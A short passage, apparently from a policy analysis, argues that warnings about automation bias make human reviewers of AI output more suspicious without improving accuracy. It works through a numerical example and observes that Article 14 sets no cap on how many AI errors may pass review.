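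Making people aware of automation bias may do little on its own. General warnings about fakes made people more suspicious but no better at telling real from fake, and a warning about automation bias might have the same effect. More suspicion would still help the reviewer in the example. If a warning moved c from 0.8 to 0.4, 36% of errors would pass instead of 52%, though false alarms would double to about 12%. But Article 14 sets no limit on the share of errors that may pass, so an organisation could train its staff about automation bias without measuring whether they catch the AI's mistakes.
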